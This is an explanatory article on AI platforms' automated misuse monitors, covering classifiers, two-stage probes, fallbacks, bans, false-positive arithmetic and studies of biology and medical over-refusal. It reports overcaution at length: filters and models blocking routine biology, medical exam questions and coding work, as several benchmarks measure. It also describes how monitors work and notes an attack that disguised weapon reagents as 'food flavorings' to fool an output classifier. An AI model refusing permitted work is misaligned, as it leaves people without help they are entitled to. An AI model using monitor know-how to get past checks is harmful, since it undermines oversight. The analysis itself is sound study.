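# Who bears the cost when automated misuse monitors on AI platforms make mistakes

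## How AI platforms detect misuse, and what counts as a mistake

Companies that offer AI models to the public forbid some uses of them, such as writing malware, planning violence and producing sexual images of children. To enforce these rules, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) run misuse monitors, which are automated systems that check prompts, outputs or account behaviour for violations. There is too much traffic for staff to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) reports that the company's monitors handle trillions of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes in and produces. Monitors make mistakes both by stopping people who are doing nothing wrong and by missing actual misuse.

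Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, belongs to the first group. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, he filed a bug report about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A safety filter had moved him to a less capable model, Opus 4.8, on the first turn of nearly every session. In one of those sessions, he had typed only "hello!". Claburn (2026) reported this complaint and several like it in The Register article *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded to him that the safeguards were too strict.

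Famulare thought the filter had reacted to text he never wrote. Claude Code sends a preamble with every request that includes the names of the user's connected tools, and one of his was called IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections. A filter trained to spot dangerous biology might flag those words. Hyrax, a company that sells code-review software, describes his diagnosis in *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026). He made it from outside the system, but it is consistent with what Anthropic now tells users. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a block can come from content the user did not type.

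### From a message to a flag

The simplest check applies to uploaded images and uses hashes, which are short codes computed from files that work as fingerprints. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes how the company compares the hashes of uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* covers a similar check, which uses images flagged by OpenAI's own child safety team and a vetted library from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. Hash-matching finds only images that somebody has already catalogued, so new images and all text need another tool.

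A classifier is a model that scores a message or exchange for how likely it is to belong to a forbidden category. The platform acts when the score passes a set threshold. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, each instructed or specially trained to detect one type of violation, and several run at once during a conversation. For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic generates artificial training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what is allowed. The rules allow college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of the most tightly restricted chemical weapons agents.

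A classifier that checks only the model's answer is easy to fool. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the output look like cooking instructions. The newer design therefore scores the question and answer together. This takes a lot of computing, so the design has two stages. A probe that needs little computing reads the numerical activity inside the model and screens all traffic, and only the exchanges it flags go to a stronger classifier for a decision. The probe can be set to flag exchanges readily, because a false alarm at that stage uses only a little more computing and the user never notices it. Users do notice OpenAI's second check. On some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI holds back the response while the check runs, then either releases it or shows the notice "This content can't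 be shown".

Some misuse can't be identified from a single message. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website, which can be innocent or abusive depending on context. Platforms therefore also monitor accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together to catch operations that look harmful only in aggregate. It also looks for unusual spikes in activity. OpenAI counts an account's recent requests about cybersecurity or biology that its systems rate as risky. If there are many, it may temporarily run extra checks on every request the account sends to the relevant models, whatever the subject.

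Some of the signals that platforms use to flag accounts are unrelated to what anyone asked an AI. Google runs systems that look for signs of hijacking or abuse across its accounts, and a payments freeze can affect a user's other Google services. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) describes a complaint by Ed Andersen, a developer. Andersen says that Google froze his payments profile after he tried to pay for fried chicken with his phone, and that the freeze stopped his advertising income and then led to his YouTube channel's suspension from the programme that pays creators.

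Human review comes late, if it happens at all. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older statement, says that rules and thresholds trigger automated actions, while staff audit the system and decide edge cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, a post about violence, says that trained personnel assess a flagged account or conversation in context. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, which covers enforcement generally, says that the team "may review flagged content". This weaker wording is probably the better guide to what happens when an ordinary message is blocked, because the user sees the block before anyone could have read the message.

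### What the platform can do after a flag

Platforms sometimes respond to suspected misuse so mildly that the user may not notice. For example, when a classifier flags a suspected attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can give the model extra instructions that make it answer more cautiously.

A warning is the lowest formal step. Anthropic warns users whose prompts it believes break its rules. It also warns businesses that use its models through the API, the interface for building them into other software, based on thresholds for their whole account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a similar arrangement for GPT-5. An organisation that repeatedly hits high risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually past seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access. OpenAI tells users of its newer models that a safety notice is not in itself a finding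 that they broke the rules.

A filter block is a stop that the provider's separate filter imposes, whatever the model would have answered, whereas the model itself writes a model refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the two as separate layers of defence, and loosening one leaves the other in place. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, API customers pay for some requests that the filter stops before any output appears, including those it classes as biology or AI development, even when the filter is wrong. Anthropic says it charges for these requests because doing so disrupts large-scale attempts to get round the safeguards and because false positives in these categories are few.

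In a fallback, the platform passes the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable's biology requests currently go to Opus 5 and its offensive-security requests to Opus 4.8, while attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. For a single message, a fallback is gentler than a block because the user still gets an answer. However, in Claude's apps the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if the flagged message is still there. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also describes rerouting flagged requests away from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Affected accounts could regain the stronger model by joining a verified-access programme, which loosens the monitors for users who prove their identity and profession.

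OpenAI requires some users to verify their identity or age and may deactivate the accounts of those who do not.

A ban can affect one person or a whole organisation. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each of its customers, so that OpenAI can block one customer without blocking the others. OpenAI blocks an identifier only when it has high confidence in the violation, and it says it currently cannot unblock one. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and a member whose own account is in good standing then has to request a review. Both companies accept appeals against bans.

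The most serious response is a report to an authority. When OpenAI identifies child sexual abuse material or child endangerment, it reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US clearing house that passes reports on to law enforcement. These reports may include information about the user as well as the content. For violence, OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps the criteria flexible because it reasons that a dangerous person may never state a target, means or time. This leaves more to the judgement of whoever reads the conversation.

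### Two errors, and three things that users call a mistake

Every decision by a monitor falls into one of four cells.

| | The monitor flags it | The monitor lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate use** | False positive: the user meets a block, a fallback or worse | Correct pass |
| **Misuse** | Correct flag | False negative: the misuse goes ahead |

The usual measures are calculated from this table. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that the monitor flags. The base rate is the share of all use that is misuse. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it can be poor even when the false-positive rate is low, because legitimate uses far outnumber misuses. Lowering the threshold moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, so a given classifier can catch more misuse only by also flagging more legitimate use.

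People often disagree about which row of the table a request belongs in. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside the scope that the company has set for it. Anthropic includes virology in that scope because it is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons. A virologist who has to grow a pathogen to develop a live vaccine is a legitimate user by any ordinary standard, but blocking her is not a false positive under Anthropic's definition.

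At least three different events go by the name of mistake, and it helps to keep them apart.

Sometimes the monitor misreads the request, as it did with Famulare's "hello!" if his diagnosis is right. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem more systematically. Fable 5's fallbacks on harmless health questions were linked to disease vocabulary and phrasing rather than unsafe intent, and "survive", "cancer" and "cured" were among the words most closely associated with them. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, describes a more serious case, in which a recruiter for cybersecurity jobs lost an account for "Cyber Abuse" after pasting in the résumés of candidates who test defences by attacking them. The recruiter attributes the ban to the résumés, but OpenAI may have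 had other grounds.

In other cases the monitor correctly applies a rule that blocks more than harmful content. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and says it did so deliberately, because the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months. The block included what the company calls a safety margin, content that is very likely benign but close to dangerous content. Anthropic narrowed that margin in August 2026, which mainly helped patients, students and clinicians, but the virologist's queries still fall back to Opus 5. A more accurate classifier would block her more reliably. Only a narrower rule or an exemption through verified access would help her.

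A monitor can also act on a proxy, a trait that tends to accompany misuse and is easier to observe, such as a location, a login pattern or a payment card. Sharma's main story is an example. In November 2026 a developer known as Noah lost his Google account while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding app. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed its anti-hijacking systems and said that AI usage had nothing to do with it. A better prompt classifier therefore could not have prevented the suspension.

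It can be hard to tell from outside whether a monitor made a mistake or correctly enforced a disputed rule. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) covers holders of Russian passports, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who say that Anthropic suspended their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic bans accounts created from unsupported locations, but it has not confirmed that nationality was the cause here. Suspending the New Zealand subscriber was a mistake if Anthropic used the passport to infer where the subscriber was. If Anthropic means to exclude Russian nationals wherever they live, the system worked as designed.

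### Who can bear the cost

The flagged user is harmed first. They may lose time, get a worse answer, pay a fee, have to hand over a passport scan, or lose everything stored in the account. The harm often extends to other people. In another post on OpenAI's forum, *My account was permanently deactivated after a single blocked search*, a user who had looked up a notorious criminal case describes losing an account that also owned the ChatGPT workspace their colleagues relied on. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the reason for the ban, but it is fairly common for employers and clients to depend on one person's account, and they lose work when that person loses access.

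When errors cluster in one group, they harm the whole group. Anthropic currently advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development, which puts everyone in those fields at a disadvantage, including people who have never set off a filter. A language community can be in the same position if a classifier often misclassifies text in its dialect.

The platform loses trust and business. After Noah's suspension, the programmer Steve Yegge said it would be months before he considered a Google model again, and other developers talked about opening throwaway accounts to try Gemini. Google restored the account within a day, but the discussion continued.

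Missed misuse can also hurt people outside the platform. In one case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the operators of several accounts sought help with phishing cryptocurrency investors and traders, which means sending them fraudulent messages to trick them into giving up passwords or money. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that its models had either refused or added nothing new, so the case is weak evidence of harm, but it does show who the targets are. These people may never have used ChatGPT, so they may have no account from which to complain, and they would not learn that a monitor had failed. In biology, where Anthropic fears that AI could help someone build a weapon, the victims could be almost anyone.

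## Why a low error rate still affects many legitimate users

A monitor's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on the base rate, the false-positive rate and the detection rate, which is the share of misuse that the monitor flags:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose a platform handles 10 million exchanges and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with a 95% detection rate flags 95 of those. If its false-positive rate is 0.05%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 legitimate exchanges, so only 95 of its 5,095 flags, just under 2%, are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the wrong flags rise to about 38,000, and only one flag in 400 is correct. Detecting all 100 harmful exchanges would hardly help, because even at the lower false-positive rate only about 2% of flags would be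 correct.

The figure of 100 harmful exchanges is an assumption. A platform can't count the misuse it misses, so it can only estimate the base rate, and the result depends heavily on that estimate.

| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Precision at a 0.05% false-positive rate | Precision at a 0.38% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 2.4% |
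| 1 in 1,000 | 66% | 20% |
| 1 in 2 | 99.95% | 99.6% |

The last row matters because developers often test monitors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety filter, warns that precision on such a balanced set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see when harm is rare. It therefore also calculates precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the pessimistic end of each error estimate, because otherwise a filter that made no false positives in a small test would appear to have perfect precision.

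In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran several monitors over 3,217 harmless coding sessions, and one monitor flagged none of them. That result is still statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.12%. If one session in 100,000 were harmful, and a monitor with that false-positive rate caught 95% of harmful sessions, more than 99% of its flags would be on harmless sessions.

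A monitor with low precision can still be useful. The one in the example stops 95 out of 100 harmful exchanges, and if those exchanges concern biological weapons, 5,000 unnecessary fallbacks may be acceptable. The same number of unnecessary bans would be much harder to defend.

### Where 0.38% and 0.05% come from

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's research on classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. To reduce refusals, they greatly expanded the list of harmless topics used to generate training examples and reset the thresholds. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the improved classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

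The increase amounts to about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that announced the paper, reports that it was not statistically significant. The improved classifiers covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same method to the prototype's wider rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%, so the low figure is partly due to the classifiers' narrow scope.

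A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that a successor flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The successor uses the two-stage design described earlier. Its first-stage probe, which uses little compute, escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to the stronger classifier (an earlier version escalated about 10%). The system then decides based on a weighted average of the two scores, which helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Out of 10 million exchanges, the probe would escalate 550,000 and the system would block about 5,000, so the second stage clears 99% of what reaches it. If the platform refused everything the probe escalated, it would block 110 times as many exchanges.

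However, the two-stage design explains less of the drop in refusals than the headline figures suggest. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the first figure is an increase in refusals per conversation and the second is a share of queries. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design on live traffic, it refused 0.073%, so the drop to 0.05% is about a third. They also measured a single-stage classifier that read questions and answers together. It refused only 0.038%, less than the final system, but needed about 40 times as much computing. The two-stage design mainly reduced the computing needed to keep refusals low.

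### Flag rates and false-positive rates

The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that was flagged, rightly or wrongly, so it is not a false-positive rate. The paper defines its figure as the proportion of queries refused, whereas Anthropic's post calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries".

If a monitor flags 0.05% of exchanges and detects 95% of harmful ones, its false-positive rate depends on how common misuse is. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, only 2% of flags are correct, so the false-positive rate is nearly the same as the flag rate. If one in 4,000 is harmful, almost half the flags are correct, and the false-positive rate is about 0.026%. Misuse can't be more common than about one exchange in 1,900, because correct flags alone would then exceed 0.05% of exchanges. To estimate the actual false-positive rate, someone has to read a sample of the flagged exchanges and decide which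 were legitimate.

A false-positive rate can also include both accidental errors and errors accepted as a matter of policy. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately builds a safety margin into its cybersecurity classifiers as well as its biology filter.

### Averages hide who gets flagged

Anthropic's researchers set their thresholds partly on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the 2026 work they typically allowed a classifier to flag 0.1% of it. Calibrating on general traffic controls the average error, but two classifiers with the same average can flag a given group's requests at very different rates. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their probe and their separate classifiers to the same 0.1%, yet the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

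The 2025 classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors.

Working chemists rarely ask a chatbot exam questions, so 26% is a poor estimate of what they would experience. The researchers also tested 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, which are closer to ordinary use. Claude refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase of 0.38 percentage points. The rate for someone doing advanced chemistry is probably between 3.4% and 26%, but the researchers did not measure any such user's actual traffic.

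A small share of conversations can account for most of a monitor's false flags. For example, if 1% of a platform's conversations are about difficult chemistry and the monitor wrongly flags 26% of those, they add 0.26 percentage points to the overall error rate. If the overall rate is 0.38%, the monitor wrongly flags only about 0.12% of other conversations, so the typical user has little reason to suspect a problem.

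The misuse monitor that Alfano and colleagues built at the AI company Reflection AI flagged 0.56% of harmless coding sessions and 5.73% of harmless computer security requests at the same setting. Raising the score required for a flag reduced the rates to 0.09% and 2.00%, but the security rate went from about ten times the coding rate to about 22 times. The exact ratio is uncertain because 0.09% represents only three sessions. The security requests also came from a test designed to provoke false refusals, so they are probably harder to classify than a security worker's average request. Still, raising the threshold seems to have helped ordinary programmers proportionally more than people whose legitimate work resembles misuse.

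The researchers had calibrated the looser setting to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in their validation data. That limit is little assurance to any particular user, because the flag rate differed tenfold between two other kinds of harmless traffic. Error rates can also change when the traffic changes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short inputs fail to generalise to long ones, so an error rate measured on short chats is a weak guide to long documents or coding sessions.

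### How errors accumulate

Anthropic runs its Fable classifiers on every user request, so a frequent user has many chances to set one off by accident. If each request independently has a chance p of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the average wrongful-block rate of 0.38%, a casual user who has 50 conversations a year with a model guarded by the 2025 classifiers has a 17% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once. For a chemist who has 50 conversations about chemistry, where the rate is 3.4%, the chance is 82%. If the chemist asks questions as hard as those in GPQA, the chance reaches 95% after ten such questions.

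The chance of a false alarm also builds up within a single answer, because the classifier scores the text as the model produces it and one high score can stop everything that follows. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens and used a running average in deployment, so that a single odd token would be less likely to block a whole response. Long sessions are harder to protect from false alarms, and the longest harmless coding session in Alfano and colleagues' test was 1.02 million tokens long.

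The formula holds only if errors are independent, and they are not. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 legitimate requests and the monitor wrongly flags 50 of the 100,000. If the errors fall at random, about 49 people are affected, nearly all only once, and they will probably succeed if they try again. But if the monitor flags a phrase that one person's software includes in every request, as Famulare believed had happened to him, all 50 flags can fall on that person. The error rate is 0.05% in both cases. Real errors fall between these extremes because people return to the same subjects and use the same vocabulary and tools. The formula therefore overstates the risk for most users and understates how often a few will be blocked.

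Correlated errors can also make an innocent account look guilty. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a misuser, and the monitor flags 95% of a misuser's requests and 0.05% of everybody else's. One flag raises the chance that a user is a misuser from 0.001% to about 2%. A second flag would raise it to 97% if it were independent of the first. Platforms that warn or ban accounts for accumulating flags rely on roughly this reasoning, which works when errors are random.

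When a monitor flags 26% of a chemist's legitimate questions, two flags leave the chance of misuse at about 1 in 7,500, even if the flags are treated as independent. A platform that applies the average error rate to this chemist will mistake the monitor's errors on chemistry questions for a pattern of abuse. To avoid this, it would need to know how often the monitor flags legitimate users who do similar work.

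### Messages, sessions and people

The same monitor can look harmless or troublesome depending on what its developer counts. Assume a false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange and independent errors:

| What the developer counts | Share with at least one false flag |
|---|---|
| Single exchanges | 0.05% |
| Sessions of 20 exchanges | 1% |
| Users with 500 exchanges a year | 22% |

All three figures are accurate. The first is useful for estimating how many flags the system will produce. The second better reflects work with an AI agent, where one false flag can interrupt a harmless session and spoil a long task, which is why Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by session. The third comes nearest to the number of people affected, but it is also the figure most distorted by assuming that errors are independent. In the example of 50 false flags among 1,000 people, the share of users affected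 is about 5% if the errors are random and 0.1% if they all hit one person. A low share of affected users can therefore mean that the monitor rarely makes mistakes, or that it constantly flags a very small number of people by mistake. To show which is true, a platform would have to publish how many flags its most-flagged legitimate users receive.

Published figures often can't be compared directly because their units differ. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, whereas the figure for the earlier system was 0.05% of queries. If a session contains 20 requests and errors are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests, roughly five times the earlier figure. If a session contains 200 requests, the rate is about 0.026%, half the earlier figure. The launch figure also includes correct flags,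 and Fable's classifiers cover more subjects.

Such figures go out of date quickly because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes when discussing independent tests of Fable 5. The August update to the biology filter, for instance, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. The later Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

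Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. On the same day, Famulare reported a fallback in nearly every one of his sessions. Both can be true because he was one of a great many users, so his sessions barely affected the average.

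## Blocked requests in biology and medicine

The near-total block on biology that Famulare apparently ran into was new with Fable 5. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had covered only a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), gives two reasons for the wider block: well-resourced malicious actors might use the model for high-risk research, and the models had become better at practical scientific work.

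Anthropic's example was the adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The company asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Its newest models beat specialised protein models at this, without any training for the task. Someone who can make such predictions can improve a therapy, and might also be able to design a dangerous virus.

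In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein designers. Most biologists could use only Fable, which passed their questions to the weaker Opus 4.8. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

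The filter also blocked work that was mostly programming. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures how much of each RNA transcript a sample contains. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable to plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. The filter immediately flagged his request and offered him Opus 4.8 instead. The most likely trigger was the genomics vocabulary in the request. Patro had already rewritten several other programs with Opus models, and he eventually finished the new salmon. He lost the time he had spent writing detailed instructions for Fable, and whatever Fable, the stronger model, would have added.

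### How the August retraining moved the boundary

Anthropic explains its biology filter with a diagram that places requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. The classifier sets a boundary on this line, and every request on the harmful side goes to the weaker model. The safety margin is the stretch between the boundary and the start of dual-use research. Without it, small scoring errors near the edge of dual-use research would let requests through, and attackers would find those errors by rewording their requests. At launch, the margin covered nearly all of ordinary biology.

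To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it on new data generated from the revised rules. Retraining can reduce both false alarms and missed dangerous content, which raising the threshold cannot do. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" flags harmful and dual-use research content. Its announcement reports a reduction in fallbacks of about 85% but gives no figure for how much dangerous content the new version misses.

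That 85% also shows how broad the launch filter was. If the mix of requests stayed the same, Anthropic was willing two months later to let Fable answer about 85% of the biology requests it had been passing to a weaker model. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September announcement of the next version, applies the figure more narrowly, to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. On that reading, the overall drop is somewhat smaller, because research questions still go to the weaker model.

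Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because Anthropic counts them as dual-use research, not as part of the margin. Anthropic acknowledges that much good medicine comes from such research. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

The two later versions have kept this arrangement. Before releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested how useful Mythos 5.1 would be for making chemical and biological weapons. It found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but still short of the next risk tier in its safety policy, and kept the restrictions on research biology. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says that Fable has strong biology safeguards so that the company can offer it to everyone. Biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos through the Life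 Sciences Verification Program. A biologist without that access still gets the weaker model for professional research.

### What the launch filter did to medical questions

The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*, a report on the August change, quotes an observer's joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and mentions users whose sessions stopped in the middle of a task. These anecdotes don't show how often the filter interfered with medical work.

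Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, measured how often AI models refused medical questions. They gave 6,845 questions from eight medical test sets to Fable 5, with its original biology filter, and to Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. On the written tests, none of the other three models refused more than 0.4% of the questions. Fable 5 answered every question in two radiology sets but left some unanswered in each of the other six sets.

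| Test | Fable 5: share refused | Fable 5: correct, when it answered | Opus 4.8: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| Questions on research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| Specialist exams, text (MedXpertQA) | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| Specialist exams, images (MedXpertQA MM) | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| Tissue images (PathVQA) | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
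| Rare-disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 99.4% | only 6 answers | 27.4% (first guess) |

The last two columns indicate how much accuracy users lose when a blocked question goes to a fallback model, which in Claude's apps would have been Opus 4.8. A medical student revising for the licensing exam would hardly have noticed, since Opus gets 95% of those questions right. A specialist asking about a difficult image would have lost much more accuracy. The comparison is rough because Fable's scores leave out the questions it refused.

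Users of software built on the API could fare worse. Okonkwo and colleagues sent their questions through the API and saw no sign of a fallback on any of the 1,945 that were refused. On the text version of the specialist exams, 87% of the refused responses were empty. In the other 13%, the filter activated after the model had written substantial clinical reasoning. A company building a hospital tool on the API would have had to set up its own fallback model or leave doctors without an answer.

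Basic science questions were refused most often. About 92% of the refused licensing questions came from Step 1, the preclinical part of the exam. Roughly 30% of all Step 1 questions were refused, compared with 3% of the rest. The researchers note that many of the refused image questions in the specialist exams also asked about mechanisms, such as how a drug acts on a receptor, although they looked like patient cases.

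The rare-disease questions list a patient's symptoms and ask for the ten likeliest diagnoses. Fable refused 1,115 of 1,122. Suspecting that the wording was to blame, since it cast the model as an adviser to a specialist physician, the researchers put all 1,115 again in neutral terms, and Fable still refused 1,011. A user who runs into this filter therefore can't expect to get past it by rephrasing. Inherited metabolic diseases of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, stayed blocked almost without exception, while in one small subset about half the cases got through, nearly all of them autoimmune diseases of adults. (The paper attributes these subset rates to the original wording, but they add up to the 1,011 refusals of the second round.)

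Okonkwo and colleagues found these results hard to reconcile with a filter meant for dual-use research. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that most requests related to biology would fall back, which would explain most of the discrepancy. It is still odd that the filter let through more than four-fifths of the licensing questions but almost none of the rare-disease cases. Fable answered two of three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused the third.

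The researchers asked each question only once per wording, and exam questions are tidier than what doctors type. The August retraining also targeted this kind of question, so the rates apply to the filter's first two months and probably overstate how often clinicians are blocked today.

### Research tasks and hidden hazards

Working scientists gained much less from the retraining, and filters other than Anthropic's also block their work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 107 biology tasks written by 14 experts. The models worked as agents that could inspect files and run tools.

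Sixty-one of the tasks are routine analyses adapted from published research. In one, the agent must design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as people developing antivenom do. The other 46 are fictional requests that conceal a hazard. One is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by examining the attached sequence file.

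The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. Depending on the combination, the agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused both kinds most often. This matters to Fable users because Opus 4.8 handled their blocked biology requests at launch. It answered nearly all of the medical exam questions, so a clinician could rely on the fallback, but a laboratory scientist might have been refused again.

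Filters caused most of these refusals. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%. Retraining the model to be less cautious would have left nine-tenths of those refusals in place.

Refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks were strongly correlated (0.91) across the 16 combinations. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the filters respond to surface wording, but a strict provider would refuse more of both kinds of task even if its filter could tell them apart. The 16 combinations also aren't all independent, because some use the same model in different agent software. Better evidence for the role of wording is that refusals were more common on the routine tasks, which contain words like "pathogen" and "immune evasion", than on the hazardous ones, whose writers had avoided such words.

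The benchmark deliberately hides its hazards in data that a text filter may never examine, so the results provide little evidence of how filters handle an attacker who asks openly. The routine tasks also carry some risk, and the paper acknowledges that an ideal agent might refuse some of them and that each developer has to choose how strict to be. A 40% block rate on these tasks is therefore not a 40% false-positive rate, especially by the definition of a company that intends to block dual-use work. The paper's authors include staff of American Wetware and LatchBio, which have a commercial interest in the question because their customers are biologists, and the tests ran on LatchBio's platform. Outsiders can see only two of the 107 tasks, because publishing the rest could help people with bad intentions.

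A filter that reasons about the biology might do better than one that reacts to words. The paper predicts that the field will move that way, but its evidence that this would help is thin so far. When the agents were asked to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. But GPT-5.5 also rejected more legitimate work. In one configuration, it rejected 20% of the routine tasks itself, in addition to the 40% that the filter had already stopped.

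### Why a refusal rate can mislead

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) argue in *RefusalBench* that refusal rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, both for a biologist who wants the fewest refusals and for a regulator who wants the most. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in their target. The first version targets a harmless human protein, the second a protein from a serious pathogen, and the third a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly regulated organisms. In May 2026 they gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each.

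They used Youden's J to measure how well a model tells the versions apart. Here, J is the refusal rate on the most dangerous targets minus the refusal rate on the harmless ones. A model scores 1 if it refuses all of the most dangerous targets and none of the harmless ones, and 0 if it refuses both at the same rate.

| Model | Refused, all prompts | Refused, harmless targets | Refused, most dangerous targets | Youden's J |
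|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refuses most often but can barely tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, so it scores about as badly as DeepSeek V3.2, which answers nearly everything. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by refusal rate but first by J.

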